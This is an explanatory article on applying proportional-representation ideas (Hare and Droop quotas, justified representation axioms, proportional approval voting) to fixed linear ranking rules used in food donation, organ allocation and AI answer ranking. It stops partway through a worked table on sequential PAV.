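# Proportional representation for a shared AI ranking rule: from electoral quotas to guaranteed shares of agreement

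## What is a shared ranking rule, and what could a fair share of it mean?

Proportional representation is the principle that a group of voters should hold seats in an elected body in proportion to its size, so a party with 30% of the votes gets about 30% of the seats in a parliament. A shared ranking rule is a fixed procedure for putting items in order. A community adopts the rule once and then applies it repeatedly to new items. Proportional election methods date from the nineteenth century, but researchers in computational social choice, the field that studies collective decisions with mathematical and computational tools, have only recently begun to ask whether those methods carry over to ranking rules.

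The charity 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh had a practical reason to want such a rule. Shops and canteens with expiring food call the charity, which picks an organisation to receive it, such as a pantry, a shelter or an after-school programme, and a volunteer drives the food over. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a study done with the charity, reports that a dispatcher on a busy day had to place more than 100 donations by hand. It also found that 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, because dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient. An algorithm could rank the possible recipients for each donation, but it would have to trade off distance against need. Sending food to the nearest recipient keeps the volunteers' drives short, but it also tends to keep the food in wealthier areas, where donors often are. Sending it where need is greatest means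 longer drives. Any single donation matters little, but over months these choices add up for both the people who eat the food and the volunteers who deliver it.

Organ allocation raises the same problem with more at stake. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and in several countries a computer program finds the swaps. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) report in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* that committees often set the priority weights in these programs ad hoc. As a proof of concept, they asked 289 people online to choose between fictional patients who differed in age, drinking and history of skin cancer, and fitted one set of weights to the pooled answers. They used the weights only to break ties between sets of swaps that gave the largest possible number of transplants. In their simulations,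 the exact weights hardly mattered as long as they ranked the patients in the same order.

The US ranks candidates for lung transplants by a weighted score. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from the national transplant network (OPTN), lists the weights used before a recent emergency change: 25% for expected survival on the waiting list, 25% for expected survival after a transplant, 15% for biological traits that make a match hard to find, 25% for being a child or a past organ donor, and 10% for the ease of getting the lungs to the patient. The candidate with the most points for a given pair of lungs has the highest priority. No such score is in force for kidneys. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) describes a design with ten attributes, whose first weights drew on a public exercise in ranking values. The project went on hold in July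 2025, according to a meeting summary from OPTN (2025).

### How a linear ranking rule works

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful treatment of the problem so far, and most of the vocabulary here comes from it. An *item* is anything the rule ranks, such as a food pantry, a patient, or one of several answers from a language model. A *feature* is a number that describes an item, such as the travel time to the pantry. A *scoring vector* is a list of weights, one for each feature. An item's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight, so an item with features x₁, …, x_d gets the score θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d under the scoring vector θ. A *linear ranking rule* scores every item this way and sorts the items from highest score to lowest.

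We can do this by hand with three invented recipients and two of the eight factors in the food study, travel time (up to 60 minutes) and neighbourhood poverty rate (up to 60%). We divide both by 60 so that they run from 0 to 1.

| Recipient | Travel time | Poverty rate | Score with weights (−1, 2) | Score with weights (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 (6 minutes) | 0.2 (12%) | 0.3 | 0.0 |
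| B | 0.4 (24 minutes) | 0.7 (42%) | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.9 (54 minutes) | 0.9 (54%) | 0.9 | −0.9 |

Someone who cares mostly about need might use the weights (−1, 2), where the first weight is negative because a long drive counts against a recipient. Recipient B then scores −1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.0, and the ranking is B, C, A. Someone who cares mostly about the volunteers' time might use (−2, 1), which gives A, B, C. Doubling both weights doubles every score without changing the order, so only the direction of a scoring vector matters. Changing the sign of both weights reverses the order.

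The three recipients form a *batch*, the set of items that the rule ranks together on one occasion. A batch of m items has m(m−1)/2 pairs, so a batch of ten has 45. The *agreement rate* of two rankings of a batch is the fraction of pairs that both put in the same order (statisticians call the number of such pairs the Kendall tau similarity). The two people above agree that B should come before C but disagree about A versus B and A versus C, so their agreement rate is one in three.

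A *type* is all the people who want exactly the same scoring vector, or the same ranking. A *group* is any set of people, whether or not they want the same thing. The volunteers of 412 Food Rescue are a group, and they would be a type only if they all put the same weights on distance and need. The *population share* of a type or group is its fraction of all people, or of the total voting weight if people do not count equally. People did not count equally in the food study, where participants on average gave 46% of the votes to the charity's own staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

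Each participant in that study ended up with a model of their own views, in most cases a linear one. For every donation, each model ranked all the recipients, and Lee and colleagues combined the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher it stands on each list. Because they did not merge the models into one scoring vector, the balance among views could differ from one donation to the next. Baharav and colleagues take up the stricter case, in which the community settles on one scoring vector and applies it to every batch. Anyone can then read the weights and know that they hold in every case, as a patient on the lung list can. However, a fixed rule cannot compensate someone in a later batch for what it denied them in an earlier one.

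### Two groups that want opposite rankings

Suppose 70% of people hold a scoring vector θ and the other 30% hold −θ, the same weights with every sign changed. Whenever the majority wants item x above item y, the minority wants y above x. Leaving exact ties aside, any ranking therefore agrees with exactly one of the two groups on each pair. A batch of ten items has 45 pairs, so the two groups' counts of agreement always add up to 45.

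If the community adopts the majority's vector, the majority agrees with the ranking of all 45 pairs in the first batch and the minority with none. The same happens in every later batch, whatever items arrive, because the two groups' weights are opposite. After a thousand batches, the majority has agreed with 45,000 pairs and the minority still with none. Averaging the two vectors in proportion to their support gives 0.7θ − 0.3θ = 0.4θ, which points the same way as θ and ranks everything identically. In ordinary politics, a minority that loses one vote may win the next because issues change and coalitions shift, but under a fixed rule there is no next vote.

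If a fair outcome gives people agreement in proportion to their numbers, the minority has a claim to 30% of the 45 pairs, or 13.5, and the majority to the other 31.5. No single ranking can deliver half a pair, but an average over many batches can. The two claims add up to all 45 pairs, so any agreement the minority gets beyond 13.5 leaves the majority with less than its share. When two types differ less sharply, they agree on some pairs, which makes both claims easier to meet.

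The example is far-fetched for food donation. The mirror image of (−1, 2) is (1, −2), the weights of a person who wants long drives to rich neighbourhoods. Baharav and colleagues computed the angles between the scoring vectors of 19 people from the food study and found that the two furthest apart were at about 110 degrees, whereas exact opposites would be at 180. Exact opposition arises much more easily in matters of taste. In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, a talk on training language models, Peters (2024) imagines that 60% of the people who rate a model's answers dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. If the majority decides each comparison separately, the combined ratings disfavour emojis on 100% of prompts. When two answers differ only in their emojis, the two groups have exactly opposite preferences, both of them reasonable.

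### Seats, parties and pairs

Proportional representation is the standard remedy for this kind of lockout in elections, and it does not depend on parties. In Ireland, as Peters points out, voters rank individual candidates, and the counting method still gives like-minded voters influence in proportion to their number. Later work on rankings draws on a theory that uses a simpler ballot. In a *multiwinner election*, voters choose a committee of fixed size from a list of candidates. On an *approval ballot*, each voter marks any number of candidates they approve of, without ranking them. The formal definition in *Justified Representation* (2025) uses only the candidates, the voters, each voter's set of approved candidates, and the committee size k.

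*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2020) gives a small example in which the winners depend on the counting method. Of 100 voters, 66 approve of candidates a, b and c, another 33 approve only of d, and one approves only of e. There are three seats. Electing the candidates with the most approvals gives the seats to a, b and c, and leaves 34 voters with no one they approve of. The committee of a, d and e gives every voter one approved member, but a single voter then gets as many seats as the group of 66. The committee of a, b and d gives the 66 voters two seats and the 33 voters one, leaving one voter without an approved member. Lackner and Skowron call all three committees sensible, but only the last is proportional in the everyday sense.

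In a ranking rule, types take the place of parties, and a seat can be either a decision or a pair of candidates within a single ranking. Peters proposes the first reading for the emoji dispute, with each prompt as a round and emojis winning 40% of the rounds. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) gives an example of the second, in which five candidates form ten pairs and three types can claim at least five, four and one of them. Approval ballots fit this second reading fairly well. Each pair has two possible winners, "x above y" and "y above x", and each person's ranking approves exactly one. Lackner and Skowron discuss a weakness of ordinary approval ballots, which don't show whether a voter opposes an unmarked candidate or is merely indifferent. Pairs avoid this ambiguity because a voter who rejects one order prefers the other.

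The analogy with committee seats is weaker when it comes to allocating them, because the pairs in a ranking can't be awarded independently. Replacing c with d in the committee above leaves a and b in place. But if a ranking puts A above B and B above C, it must also put A above C, whether or not anyone meant to award that pair. A linear rule restricts the possible rankings much further. If ten items have two features each, turning the scoring vector through a full circle changes the order of each of the 45 pairs twice, so the rule can produce at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. The community must also fix the vector's direction before seeing the items.

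The recent dispute over the lung score involves this kind of entanglement. To cut travel distances and discourage hospitals from bypassing the official order, the transplant network's board raised the weight on ease of placement from 10% to 15% and, as OPTN explains, shrank every other weight in proportion. Points for children fell from 20 to 18.9, and points for a hard-to-match blood type fell from 5 to 4.7. One public commenter, Neeraj Sinha, objected that the change "trades away equity to solve an operational problem". As a fallback, he proposed taking all five points from children's priority, so that only children would lose points. Either way, changing the weight on one feature affects every comparison between patients who differ on it, in every later batch.

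A fixed rule can sometimes divide the pairs between opposed types. Suppose the 70% have the weights (−1, 2) from the table, which rank the recipients B, C, A, and the 30% have the reverse ranking, A, C, B. If the community scores recipients by poverty rate alone, with weights (0, 1), the ranking is C, B, A. The majority agrees with two of the three pairs and the minority with one, roughly 67% against 33%, which is as close to 70 and 30 as three pairs allow. This result depends on the choice of recipients. With three others, the same weights might leave the minority with nothing, so any guarantee about a fixed rule has to be about its average over many batches. Can a community choose one ranking rule, once, so that every type, and if possible every group, agrees over time with at least its population share of the pairs, much as a party in a proportional election gets its share of the seats?

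## What do the Hare and Droop quotas promise a group?

A party with 30% of the votes cannot hold exactly 30% of three seats, because that would be nine-tenths of a seat. Proportional elections need a way to turn vote shares into whole seats, and many use a *quota*, a number of votes that earns a group one seat. A group's *entitlement* is the number of seats its votes earn under the quota. The two standard quotas are the Hare quota, which divides the votes by the number of seats, and the Droop quota, which divides them by one more than that.

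### The price of a seat

Thomas Hare, a Victorian electoral reformer, published his voting scheme in an 1859 treatise, and the philosopher John Stuart Mill described it admiringly in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). The *Hare quota* is the number of voters, n, divided by the number of seats, k. Voters list candidates in order of preference, and a candidate who reaches the quota wins a seat, even if the votes come from all over the country. Votes beyond the quota pass to the next name on the voter's list, as do votes for candidates who cannot win. This procedure is the core of the single transferable vote (STV), which Ireland uses. Each 1/k of the electorate controls one of the k seats, so every member of parliament would represent what Mill called "a unanimous constituency".

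In *On Methods of Electing Representatives*, a paper he read to the Statistical Society in 1881, the English lawyer Henry Droop argued that Hare had set the quota too high. He looked for the smallest number of votes that guarantees a candidate a seat, however everyone else votes. This number, now called the *Droop quota*, is the smallest whole number above n/(k+1). In his own example, 10,000 electors cast twelve votes each to fill nine seats. A tenth of the 120,000 votes is 12,000, so the quota is 12,001. If nine candidates have 12,001 votes each, only 11,991 remain, too few for a tenth candidate to catch any of them. If the nine had only 12,000 each, a tenth candidate could tie with them.

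The same reasoning shows that k+1 groups with no members in common can never all reach a Droop quota. The quota is greater than n/(k+1), so together they would need more than n voters. With 100 voters and three seats, the Droop quota is 26, and four groups of 26 would need 104 voters. At a quota of 25, four groups could each claim one of the three seats. The Droop quota is therefore the smallest whole-number quota at which groups can never be entitled to more seats than there are.

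The Hare quota for the same election is 33.3. A united group of 30 voters is guaranteed a seat under Droop's quota but not under Hare's, though it might still win one in a Hare count if the other votes happen to scatter.

With a single seat, the Hare quota is the whole electorate, so it protects a candidate only if everyone supports them. The Droop quota is a bare majority, or 51 of 100 voters. Casey and Elkind, in *Justified Representation*, cite this case to show how little the Hare quota requires of a voting rule when seats are few. *The Expanding Approvals Rule* (2017), by Aziz and Lee, gives the same case as a reason to prefer Droop. Another reason it gives is that under STV with the Droop quota, a slight majority of voters gets a slight majority of seats.

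The Hare quota cannot guarantee a majority of seats to a majority of voters. In *Hare vs Droop*, a guest article for the Electoral Reform Society, Difford (2021) imagines an election with 960 voters and three seats. The Mountain Party has 510 votes, 340 for its first candidate and 170 for its second. The Sea Party has 450, split 226 and 224. Under the Hare quota of 320, the first Mountain candidate wins and passes on a surplus of 20 votes. The second then has only 190 and is eliminated in last place, so the Sea Party takes the other two seats with a minority of the votes. Under the Droop quota of 241, the surplus is 99, so the second Mountain candidate reaches 269 votes and wins a seat.

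Droop had worked through a similar case because Denmark also set its quota by dividing votes by seats. A Danish minister named Andrae had independently invented much the same system as Hare's. Suppose that two parties with 360 and 340 votes each run four candidates for seven seats. Andrae's quota is 100 and Droop's is 88. If the larger party's candidates receive 110, 104, 100 and 46 first choices, the fourth gains only 14 surplus votes under Andrae's quota and ends with 60. The smaller party can then win four of the seven seats by spreading its votes evenly, 85 to a candidate. Under Droop's quota, the larger party's fourth candidate finishes with 96 votes however the party's first choices are distributed, and the smaller party gains nothing by organising. Several Danes had told Droop that their electors calculated in this way a good deal. He thought the two quotas were too close to matter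 in the 658-seat parliament Hare had in mind, but considerably different in constituencies with three to eight seats.

Difford reports that the Hare quota's defenders still argue it typically gives slightly more proportional results and treats smaller parties better. He also notes a drawback in STV counts, where the last winners almost always fall short of the quota. Most STV elections today use the Droop quota, including national elections in Australia, Ireland and Malta.

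Rounding the quota up to a whole number makes sense when officials move paper ballots between piles, but it can distort the result. *Another Note on the Droop Quota and Rounding* (Janson, 2011) gives an example with nine seats and two parties, one with 71 votes and the other with 30. The exact quota, n/(k+1), is 10.1, which rounds up to 11. Since 71 is more than seven times 10.1 but less than seven times 11, the larger party wins seven seats with the exact quota and six with the rounded one. If every vote is multiplied by ten, the larger party wins seven seats with the rounded quota too. In another example, a party with 500 votes against 99 wins all five seats, but loses one if it gains a single vote, because the rounded quota rises from 100 to 101.

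Claims to several seats are therefore better calculated from the exact quota. A group earns ℓ seats under Hare if it has at least ℓ × n/k voters, and under Droop if it has more than ℓ × n/(k+1).

### Who counts as a group?

Party lists settle this question in advance because a group is everyone who voted for the same list. The usual guarantee is the *quota rule*, which says that a party's seats should equal its share of the vote times the total number of seats, rounded either down or up. A party with 33% of the votes for 45 seats is due 14.85 seats, so the rule allows 14 or 15. The rule sets both a maximum and a minimum, and the minimum is the Hare entitlement.

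Voters don't declare a party on ranked ballots, so the philosopher Michael Dummett proposed a substitute in 1984, the *solid coalition*. Voters form a solid coalition behind a set of candidates when they all rank the whole set above all other candidates, even if they disagree about the order within it. *Proportionality for solid coalitions* requires that a coalition with ℓ quotas of voters gets at least ℓ winners from its set, or the whole set if the set has fewer than ℓ candidates.

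In this example, nine voters are filling three seats, so the Hare quota is three. Their preferences are adapted from an example in *The Expanding Approvals Rule*. Six voters rank e₁ first, e₂ second and e₃ third. The other three all rank the same four candidates at the top, in different orders. The six voters make up two quotas and form a solid coalition for e₁ and e₂, so both must win. The other three make up one quota, so one of their four favourites must win, though the axiom doesn't specify which.

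The choice of quota changes which coalitions have a claim to a seat. In an example from *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences* (2024), the Hare quota is 4 and the exact Droop quota is 8/3, as happens with eight voters and two seats. A solid coalition of three voters therefore has a claim to a seat under Droop but not under Hare.

A voter who ranks even one outsider among a solid coalition's favourites no longer belongs to it, so on real ballots the Hare version can have no effect. *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (2024) examined elections in which a losing candidate's presence changed who won. In 21 of them, every possible committee of the right size satisfied the Hare version, because no coalition was large and united enough to rule any out. The Droop version did significantly restrict who could win.

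Droop's lower threshold also has a drawback when an organiser sees only a sample of the ballots. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) proves that no procedure can learn from samples how to satisfy the Droop version of proportionality for solid coalitions. For the Hare version, the required sample grows at least roughly with the cube of the number of seats, k. The two quotas differ by 1/(k(k+1)) of the electorate, and this margin can absorb sampling error in the Hare version. Hare therefore has an advantage wherever a community can consult only some of its members.

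On approval ballots, the justified representation axioms (JR, PJR and EJR) give the same kind of guarantee to groups of voters who approve of the same candidates.

### How much harder is the Droop promise to keep?

Every group that reaches a Hare quota also reaches a Droop quota, so any committee that satisfies the Droop guarantee also satisfies the Hare guarantee. A committee that satisfies the Hare guarantee often fails the Droop one. Casey and Elkind measured how often this happens in simulated approval elections with 500 voters, 50 candidates and 10 seats, where the Hare quota is 50 and the Droop quota is 46. They used more voters than the 100 in an earlier experiment by Brill and Peters because with 100 voters both quotas would have been 10.

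They drew the voters' ballots from three probabilistic models:

- The *resampling* model starts from one central ballot and redraws some of the voters' choices at random.
- The *noise* model makes a ballot less likely the more it differs from the central one.
- The *truncated urn* model draws a ranking from an urn for each voter, who approves the top part of it, and then puts extra copies of that ranking back, so later voters tend to repeat earlier ones.

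In each model, one setting determined roughly what fraction of the candidates each voter approved (20%, 40%, 60% or 80%), and another, with 100 values, controlled how similar the ballots were. Casey and Elkind ran each of the 1,200 combinations of model and settings 400 times.

In their first experiment, Casey and Elkind picked ten winners at random and checked two axioms, each with both quotas. The weaker axiom, JR, requires that whenever one quota of voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters approves a winner. Random committees met it easily in many settings, and the Droop version was only slightly harder to meet, mostly when voters approved few candidates. The stronger axiom, EJR+, covers groups large enough to deserve several winners. Random committees met its Hare version far less often and its Droop version least often, especially when voters approved 80% of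 the candidates. Casey and Elkind present these results as curves and describe the gaps in words, but give no summary rate for either axiom.

The difference between the two quotas grows with the number of seats a group claims. A group needs 50 voters for one seat under Hare and 46 under Droop, but for nine seats it needs 450 under Hare and 410 under Droop. When voters approve most candidates, many groups are about the size needed for nine seats, which probably explains why the gap for EJR+ was widest there.

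A random committee is a weak baseline, so the second experiment used a committee chosen by the method of equal shares, which gives voters equal budgets to spend jointly on candidates they approve. In its standard form, this method always satisfies the Hare versions of both axioms. In the simulations it rarely failed Droop JR, but over a large range of settings it rarely or never satisfied Droop EJR+. A rule can therefore be strongly proportional by the Hare standard and still regularly give groups less than the Droop standard guarantees.

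The third experiment varied the number of seats from one to nine, with 100 voters and 50, 100 or 200 candidates. Each voter approved each candidate independently with the same probability, and Casey and Elkind ran 500 elections per setting. They stopped at nine seats because the two quotas are nearly equal beyond that. Even near nine seats, they found a meaningful difference between the two versions of EJR+ for some approval probabilities. Real voters' opinions come in clusters, unlike the independent approvals in this experiment, and Casey and Elkind call for tests on real ballots.

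### From seats to pairs

A ranking has pairs to share out instead of seats. Suppose there are k pairs and a type makes up a fraction α of a population of size n. The type has αn members and a Hare quota is n/k, so the type fills αk quotas. Its Hare entitlement is αk rounded down. Under Droop, the type needs more than ℓ × n/(k+1) members to be entitled to ℓ pairs, so its entitlement is the largest whole number below α(k+1).

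A batch of ten items has k = 45 pairs. A type with a 33% share has αk = 14.85 and α(k+1) = 15.18, so it is entitled to 14 pairs under Hare and 15 under Droop. Its entitlements in batches of other sizes are as follows.

| Items in the batch | Pairs | 33% of the pairs | Hare entitlement | Droop entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.98 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.3 | 3 | 3 |
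| 10 | 45 | 14.85 | 14 | 15 |
| 20 | 190 | 62.7 | 62 | 63 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 404.25 | 404 | 404 |

The Droop entitlement is either equal to the Hare entitlement or one pair larger. Let h be the Hare entitlement, so that αk is at least h and less than h + 1. The Droop entitlement is the largest whole number below α(k+1), which equals αk + α. Since α(k+1) is greater than h, the Droop entitlement is at least h. Since α is at most 1, α(k+1) is less than h + 2, so the Droop entitlement is at most h + 1.

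A type gets the extra pair when the fractional part of αk is greater than 1 − α. A type with 10% of the population needs a fraction above 0.9, while a type with 70% needs one above only 0.3, so the Droop quota rounds up more often for large types than for small ones. In a batch of ten, the two opposed types from the earlier example, with 70% and 30% of the people, have shares of 31.5 and 13.5 pairs. The Hare entitlements are 31 and 13, which leaves one pair unassigned. The Droop entitlements are 32 and 13, so the majority gets that pair.

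In very small batches, the minority can gain from the Droop quota. With three recipients and three pairs, the Hare quota entitles the larger of the same two types to two pairs and the smaller to none, while the Droop quota entitles them to two and one. Ranking the three food pantries by poverty rate alone matched the Droop entitlements exactly. The Hare quota would also have permitted a ranking that gave the minority none.

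Droop entitlements never add up to more pairs than exist. Each type's entitlement is below its share times k+1, and the shares of all types add up to 1, so the total is below k+1 and therefore at most k. This does not prove that some ranking satisfies all the claims at once. Casey and Elkind prove their Droop results for committees, where any candidates can serve together, but the pairs in a ranking constrain one another. Lederer's guarantee for rankings is a Hare guarantee.

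The choice of quota matters more when the community calculates entitlements separately for each batch than when it pools pairs across batches. Suppose a rule ranks a thousand batches of ten items, which gives 45,000 pairs. With separate calculations, the 33% type is entitled to a total of 14,000 pairs under Hare and 15,000 under Droop, or 31.1% against 33.3%. With pooling, both quotas give 14,850, exactly 33%. For other population shares, the pooled entitlements can differ by one pair, which is negligible out of 45,000. A guarantee about a rule's average over many batches can therefore use the population share itself as its target, without choosing between Hare and Droop.

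## How does proportional approval voting meet these quotas?

Proportional approval voting (PAV), proposed by the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele in 1895, elects a committee of fixed size from approval ballots. It gives large groups of like-minded voters the representation they are due under both the Hare and the Droop quotas, even though its definition doesn't include a quota. To see why, we first need to define what a group can claim when its members agree on only some candidates.

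### What a group can claim

With n voters and k seats, a group is *ℓ-cohesive* if it has at least ℓ × n/k members (ℓ Hare quotas) and all of them approve the same ℓ candidates, and perhaps others. Three axioms set out what such groups must get:

- *Justified representation* (JR): in every 1-cohesive group, at least one member approves a winner.
- *Proportional justified representation* (PJR): for every ℓ, the members of an ℓ-cohesive group approve at least ℓ winners between them.
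- *Extended justified representation* (EJR): for every ℓ, at least one member of an ℓ-cohesive group approves ℓ or more winners.

EJR implies PJR, and PJR implies JR. The Droop versions apply the same requirements to every group with more than ℓ × n/(k+1) members. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) introduced JR and EJR, and *Proportional Justified Representation* (Sánchez-Fernández, Elkind and colleagues, 2016) introduced PJR.

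An invented election with four voters and four seats separates the three. The Hare quota is one voter.

| Voter | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, x, y |
| 2 | b, x, y |
| 3 | c, e |
| 4 | d |

Voters 1 and 2 make up two quotas and agree on x and y, so they are a 2-cohesive group.

| Committee | What voters 1 and 2 get | Strongest axiom it satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| x, c, d, e | One winner between them | JR |
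| a, b, c, d | Two winners between them, one each | PJR |
| x, y, c, d | Two winners each | EJR |

EJR requires only one member of each cohesive group to be well represented, because requiring this for every member can be impossible, even when the group is entitled to only one seat. Suppose four voters fill two seats, so the quota is two. One voter approves a, b and c, and the other three approve only a, only b and only c, respectively. The first voter forms a 1-cohesive group with each of the others, so representing every member would take all three candidates, one more than there are seats.

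The difficulty does not arise for a type, whose members all cast the same ballot. They approve the same winners, so PJR and EJR both guarantee each member ℓ approved winners. The two axioms differ only for groups whose members have similar but not identical views. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues prove that if k divides n, the members of an ℓ-cohesive group approve at least (ℓ−1)/2 winners on average under EJR. The guarantee under PJR is much weaker. For example, if n voters fill n seats and all approve the same n candidates, plus one personal favourite each, a committee of personal favourites satisfies PJR. Each voter then approves one winner, whereas electing the shared candidates would give each voter n.

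They nevertheless saw a case for PJR, because EJR can conflict with the ideal that each winner represents an equal, separate part of the electorate. In their example, eight voters fill four seats. Candidates c₁ to c₄ have two supporters each, and one supporter of each also approves c₅ and c₆. Only the committee of c₁ to c₄ splits the voters into four pairs, each with its own representative. But the four voters who approve both c₅ and c₆ make up two quotas, and none of them approves two winners, so this committee fails EJR.

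### Why the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3

Under PAV, a voter adds one point to a committee's score for the first member they approve of, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. A voter who approves of j members therefore adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j. PAV elects the committee with the highest score.

In the earlier election with three seats, 66 voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve d, and one approves e. The committee of a, b and c scores 66 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 121. The committee of a, d and e scores 66 + 33 + 1 = 100. The committee of a, b and d scores 66 × 1.5 + 33 = 132, the highest possible, so the 66 voters get two seats and the 33 get one.

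The weights produce proportional results because they track the number of voters per seat. If a bloc of v voters casts identical ballots, its j-th seat adds v/j points to the score, which is the bloc's number of voters per seat once it has j seats. A seat therefore adds the most points if it goes to the bloc that would have the most voters per seat after getting it. When all voters belong to blocs with separate lists of candidates, this is the D'Hondt method for dividing seats among parties.

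Aziz and colleagues prove that no other weights satisfy EJR if the first weight is 1. Two small elections adapted from their proof show why. In the first, the second weight is 0.6 instead of 0.5. There are 64 voters and eight seats, so the quota is eight voters. Four blocs of 14 voters have two candidates each, and a bloc of eight has one. That makes nine candidates, so one must lose. Dropping the small bloc's candidate lowers the total score by eight points, while dropping a large bloc's second candidate lowers it by 14 × 0.6 = 8.4. The small bloc therefore gets no seat, although it fills a quota. At a weight of 0.5, a large bloc's second candidate would add only seven points and would lose instead.

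Giving a voter's second elected candidate a weight of 0.4 is unfair to large blocs. Suppose 42 voters fill seven seats, so the quota is six. A bloc of 12 voters has two candidates, and six blocs of five voters have one each. The large bloc's second candidate adds 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 points, less than the five points from each small bloc's candidate, so the large bloc gets only one seat although it has enough voters for two. With a weight of 0.5, its second candidate would add six points and win a seat.

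### The exchange proof

The general proof covers groups that overlap and disagree, as well as tidy blocs. Suppose that a committee of k winners breaks the EJR promise to a group of s voters. All s voters approve the same ℓ candidates, but none of them approves more than ℓ−1 winners. At least one of the shared candidates must have lost, because otherwise every member would approve ℓ winners. Call this candidate c. Putting c in the place of one winner gives k possible swaps. Janson (2018), in *Thresholds quantifying proportionality criteria for election methods*, adds up the changes in score over all k of them:

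1. A voter outside the group who approves j winners loses at most 1/j when one of those winners leaves, and nothing when any other winner leaves. Over all the swaps, this voter loses at most j × 1/j = 1 point.
2. A group member who approves j winners loses nothing when one of them makes way for c, since the member approves c too. In each of the other k−j swaps, the member gains 1/(j+1). Because j is at most ℓ−1, the member gains at least (k−ℓ+1)/ℓ points over all the swaps.
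3. With s members and n−s other voters, the changes add up to at least s(k−ℓ+1)/ℓ − (n−s), which simplifies to s(k+1)/ℓ − n.

This total is positive whenever s is greater than ℓ × n/(k+1). At least one swap must then raise the score, so PAV would not have elected this committee. The threshold for s is the Droop one, so PAV satisfies the Droop version of EJR and therefore the Hare version too. Aziz and colleagues had already proved that PAV satisfies the Hare version, using a similar argument.

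We can check the sum on the four-voter election and the committee of a, b, c and d, which fails EJR. The group is voters 1 and 2, and the missing candidate is x. Replacing a with x leaves voter 1 with one approved winner and gives voter 2 a second, so the score rises by half a point. Replacing b with x also adds half a point, with the two voters' roles swapped. Replacing c or d with x adds half a point for each of voters 1 and 2 but loses a full point for voter 3 or 4, so the score stays the same. The four changes add up to 1, which equals the bound of 2 × 5/2 − 4.

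The proof assumes that c can replace any single winner, which is always true on an ordinary committee. In *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making*, Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron (2023) prove that when other constraints limit which candidates can win together, PAV keeps a suitably generalised form of its guarantee if and only if the constraints form a *matroid*. In a matroid, whenever one permissible set is smaller than another, some member of the larger set can be added to the smaller one without breaking a constraint. So if c can enter after several winners leave, c can also enter after just one of them leaves.

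Separate yes-or-no decisions form a matroid, but rankings do not, because their pairs depend on one another. To put C above A in the ranking A, B, C, we must also reverse a second pair, and the sum above leaves out the loss to people who wanted that pair in its original order. A ranking could still be proportional, but we cannot establish that with this proof.

According to Lackner and Skowron, when PAV elects a committee, the members of an ℓ-cohesive group approve at least ℓ−1 winners on average, twice the average that EJR alone guarantees.

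PAV is weaker for groups that agree on few candidates. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, 20 voters fill ten seats, so the quota is two. Three voters approve x₁ and y, another three approve x₁ and z, and the other 14 approve x₂ to x₁₀. PAV elects x₁ to x₁₀, which gives each of the first six voters one approved winner. Those six make up three quotas, and if three seats went to x₁, y and z, each of them would have two approved winners. EJR does not guarantee any of them a second, because x₁ is the only candidate all six approve.

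A committee is in the *core* if no group can use its proportional share of the seats to improve the result for all its members. Whether every election has such a committee was an open question for years, until Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that it does. They also proved that a computer can find one in polynomial time. Their rule also relies on a swap argument, but it scores each committee together with a set of payments from voters to winners. PAV itself can select a core committee for up to eight seats if it breaks ties suitably.

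### Finding a good committee quickly

Computing a PAV winner is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. With 50 candidates and ten seats, there are more than ten billion possible committees.

The exchange proof suggests a way around this, because it uses only the fact that no single swap raises the score. A computer can start with any committee, make swaps that raise the score, and stop when none is left. However, some swaps raise the score only slightly, and *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism* (Baychkov, 2026) notes that an unrestricted search can take more than polynomially many steps. The usual remedy is to ignore very small improvements.

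Casey and Elkind show in *Justified Representation* that the search can ignore any swap that gains less than 1/k² without losing the Droop guarantee. Group sizes are whole numbers, so a group larger than ℓ × n/(k+1) has at least (ℓn+1)/(k+1) members. With this bound, the changes summed in the exchange proof total at least 1/ℓ. There are k swaps, so the best one gains at least 1/(ℓk), which is at least 1/k². If no swap gains at least 1/k², then no group has a valid complaint.

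The search also has to stop before long. With 100 voters and ten seats, no committee can score more than 100 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 293. Each swap adds at least 0.01, so the search makes at most about 29,300 swaps. The final committee might not have the highest PAV score, but it satisfies the Droop version of EJR+, a slightly stronger axiom than EJR.

### Filling one seat at a time

Thiele also proposed a simpler procedure, *sequential PAV*, which Sweden used briefly in the early 1900s. It fills the seats one by one, each time electing the candidate who adds most to the PAV score. A voter who approves j of the candidates elected so far adds 1/(j+1) for the next candidate they approve.

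Suppose 70 voters approve all the candidates on list A and only those, and 30 do the same for list B. If A already holds a seats and B holds b, electing another candidate from A adds 70/(a + 1) to the total score, and electing another from B adds 30/(b + 1).

| Seat | Next A candidate | Next B candidate | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | A |
| 2 | 35 | 30 | A |
| 3 | 23.3 | 30 | B |
| 4 | 23.3 | 15 | A |
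| 5 | 17.5 | 15 | A |
| 6 | 14 | 15 | B |
| 7 | 14 | 10 | A |
| 8 | 11.7 | 10 | A |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | tie |
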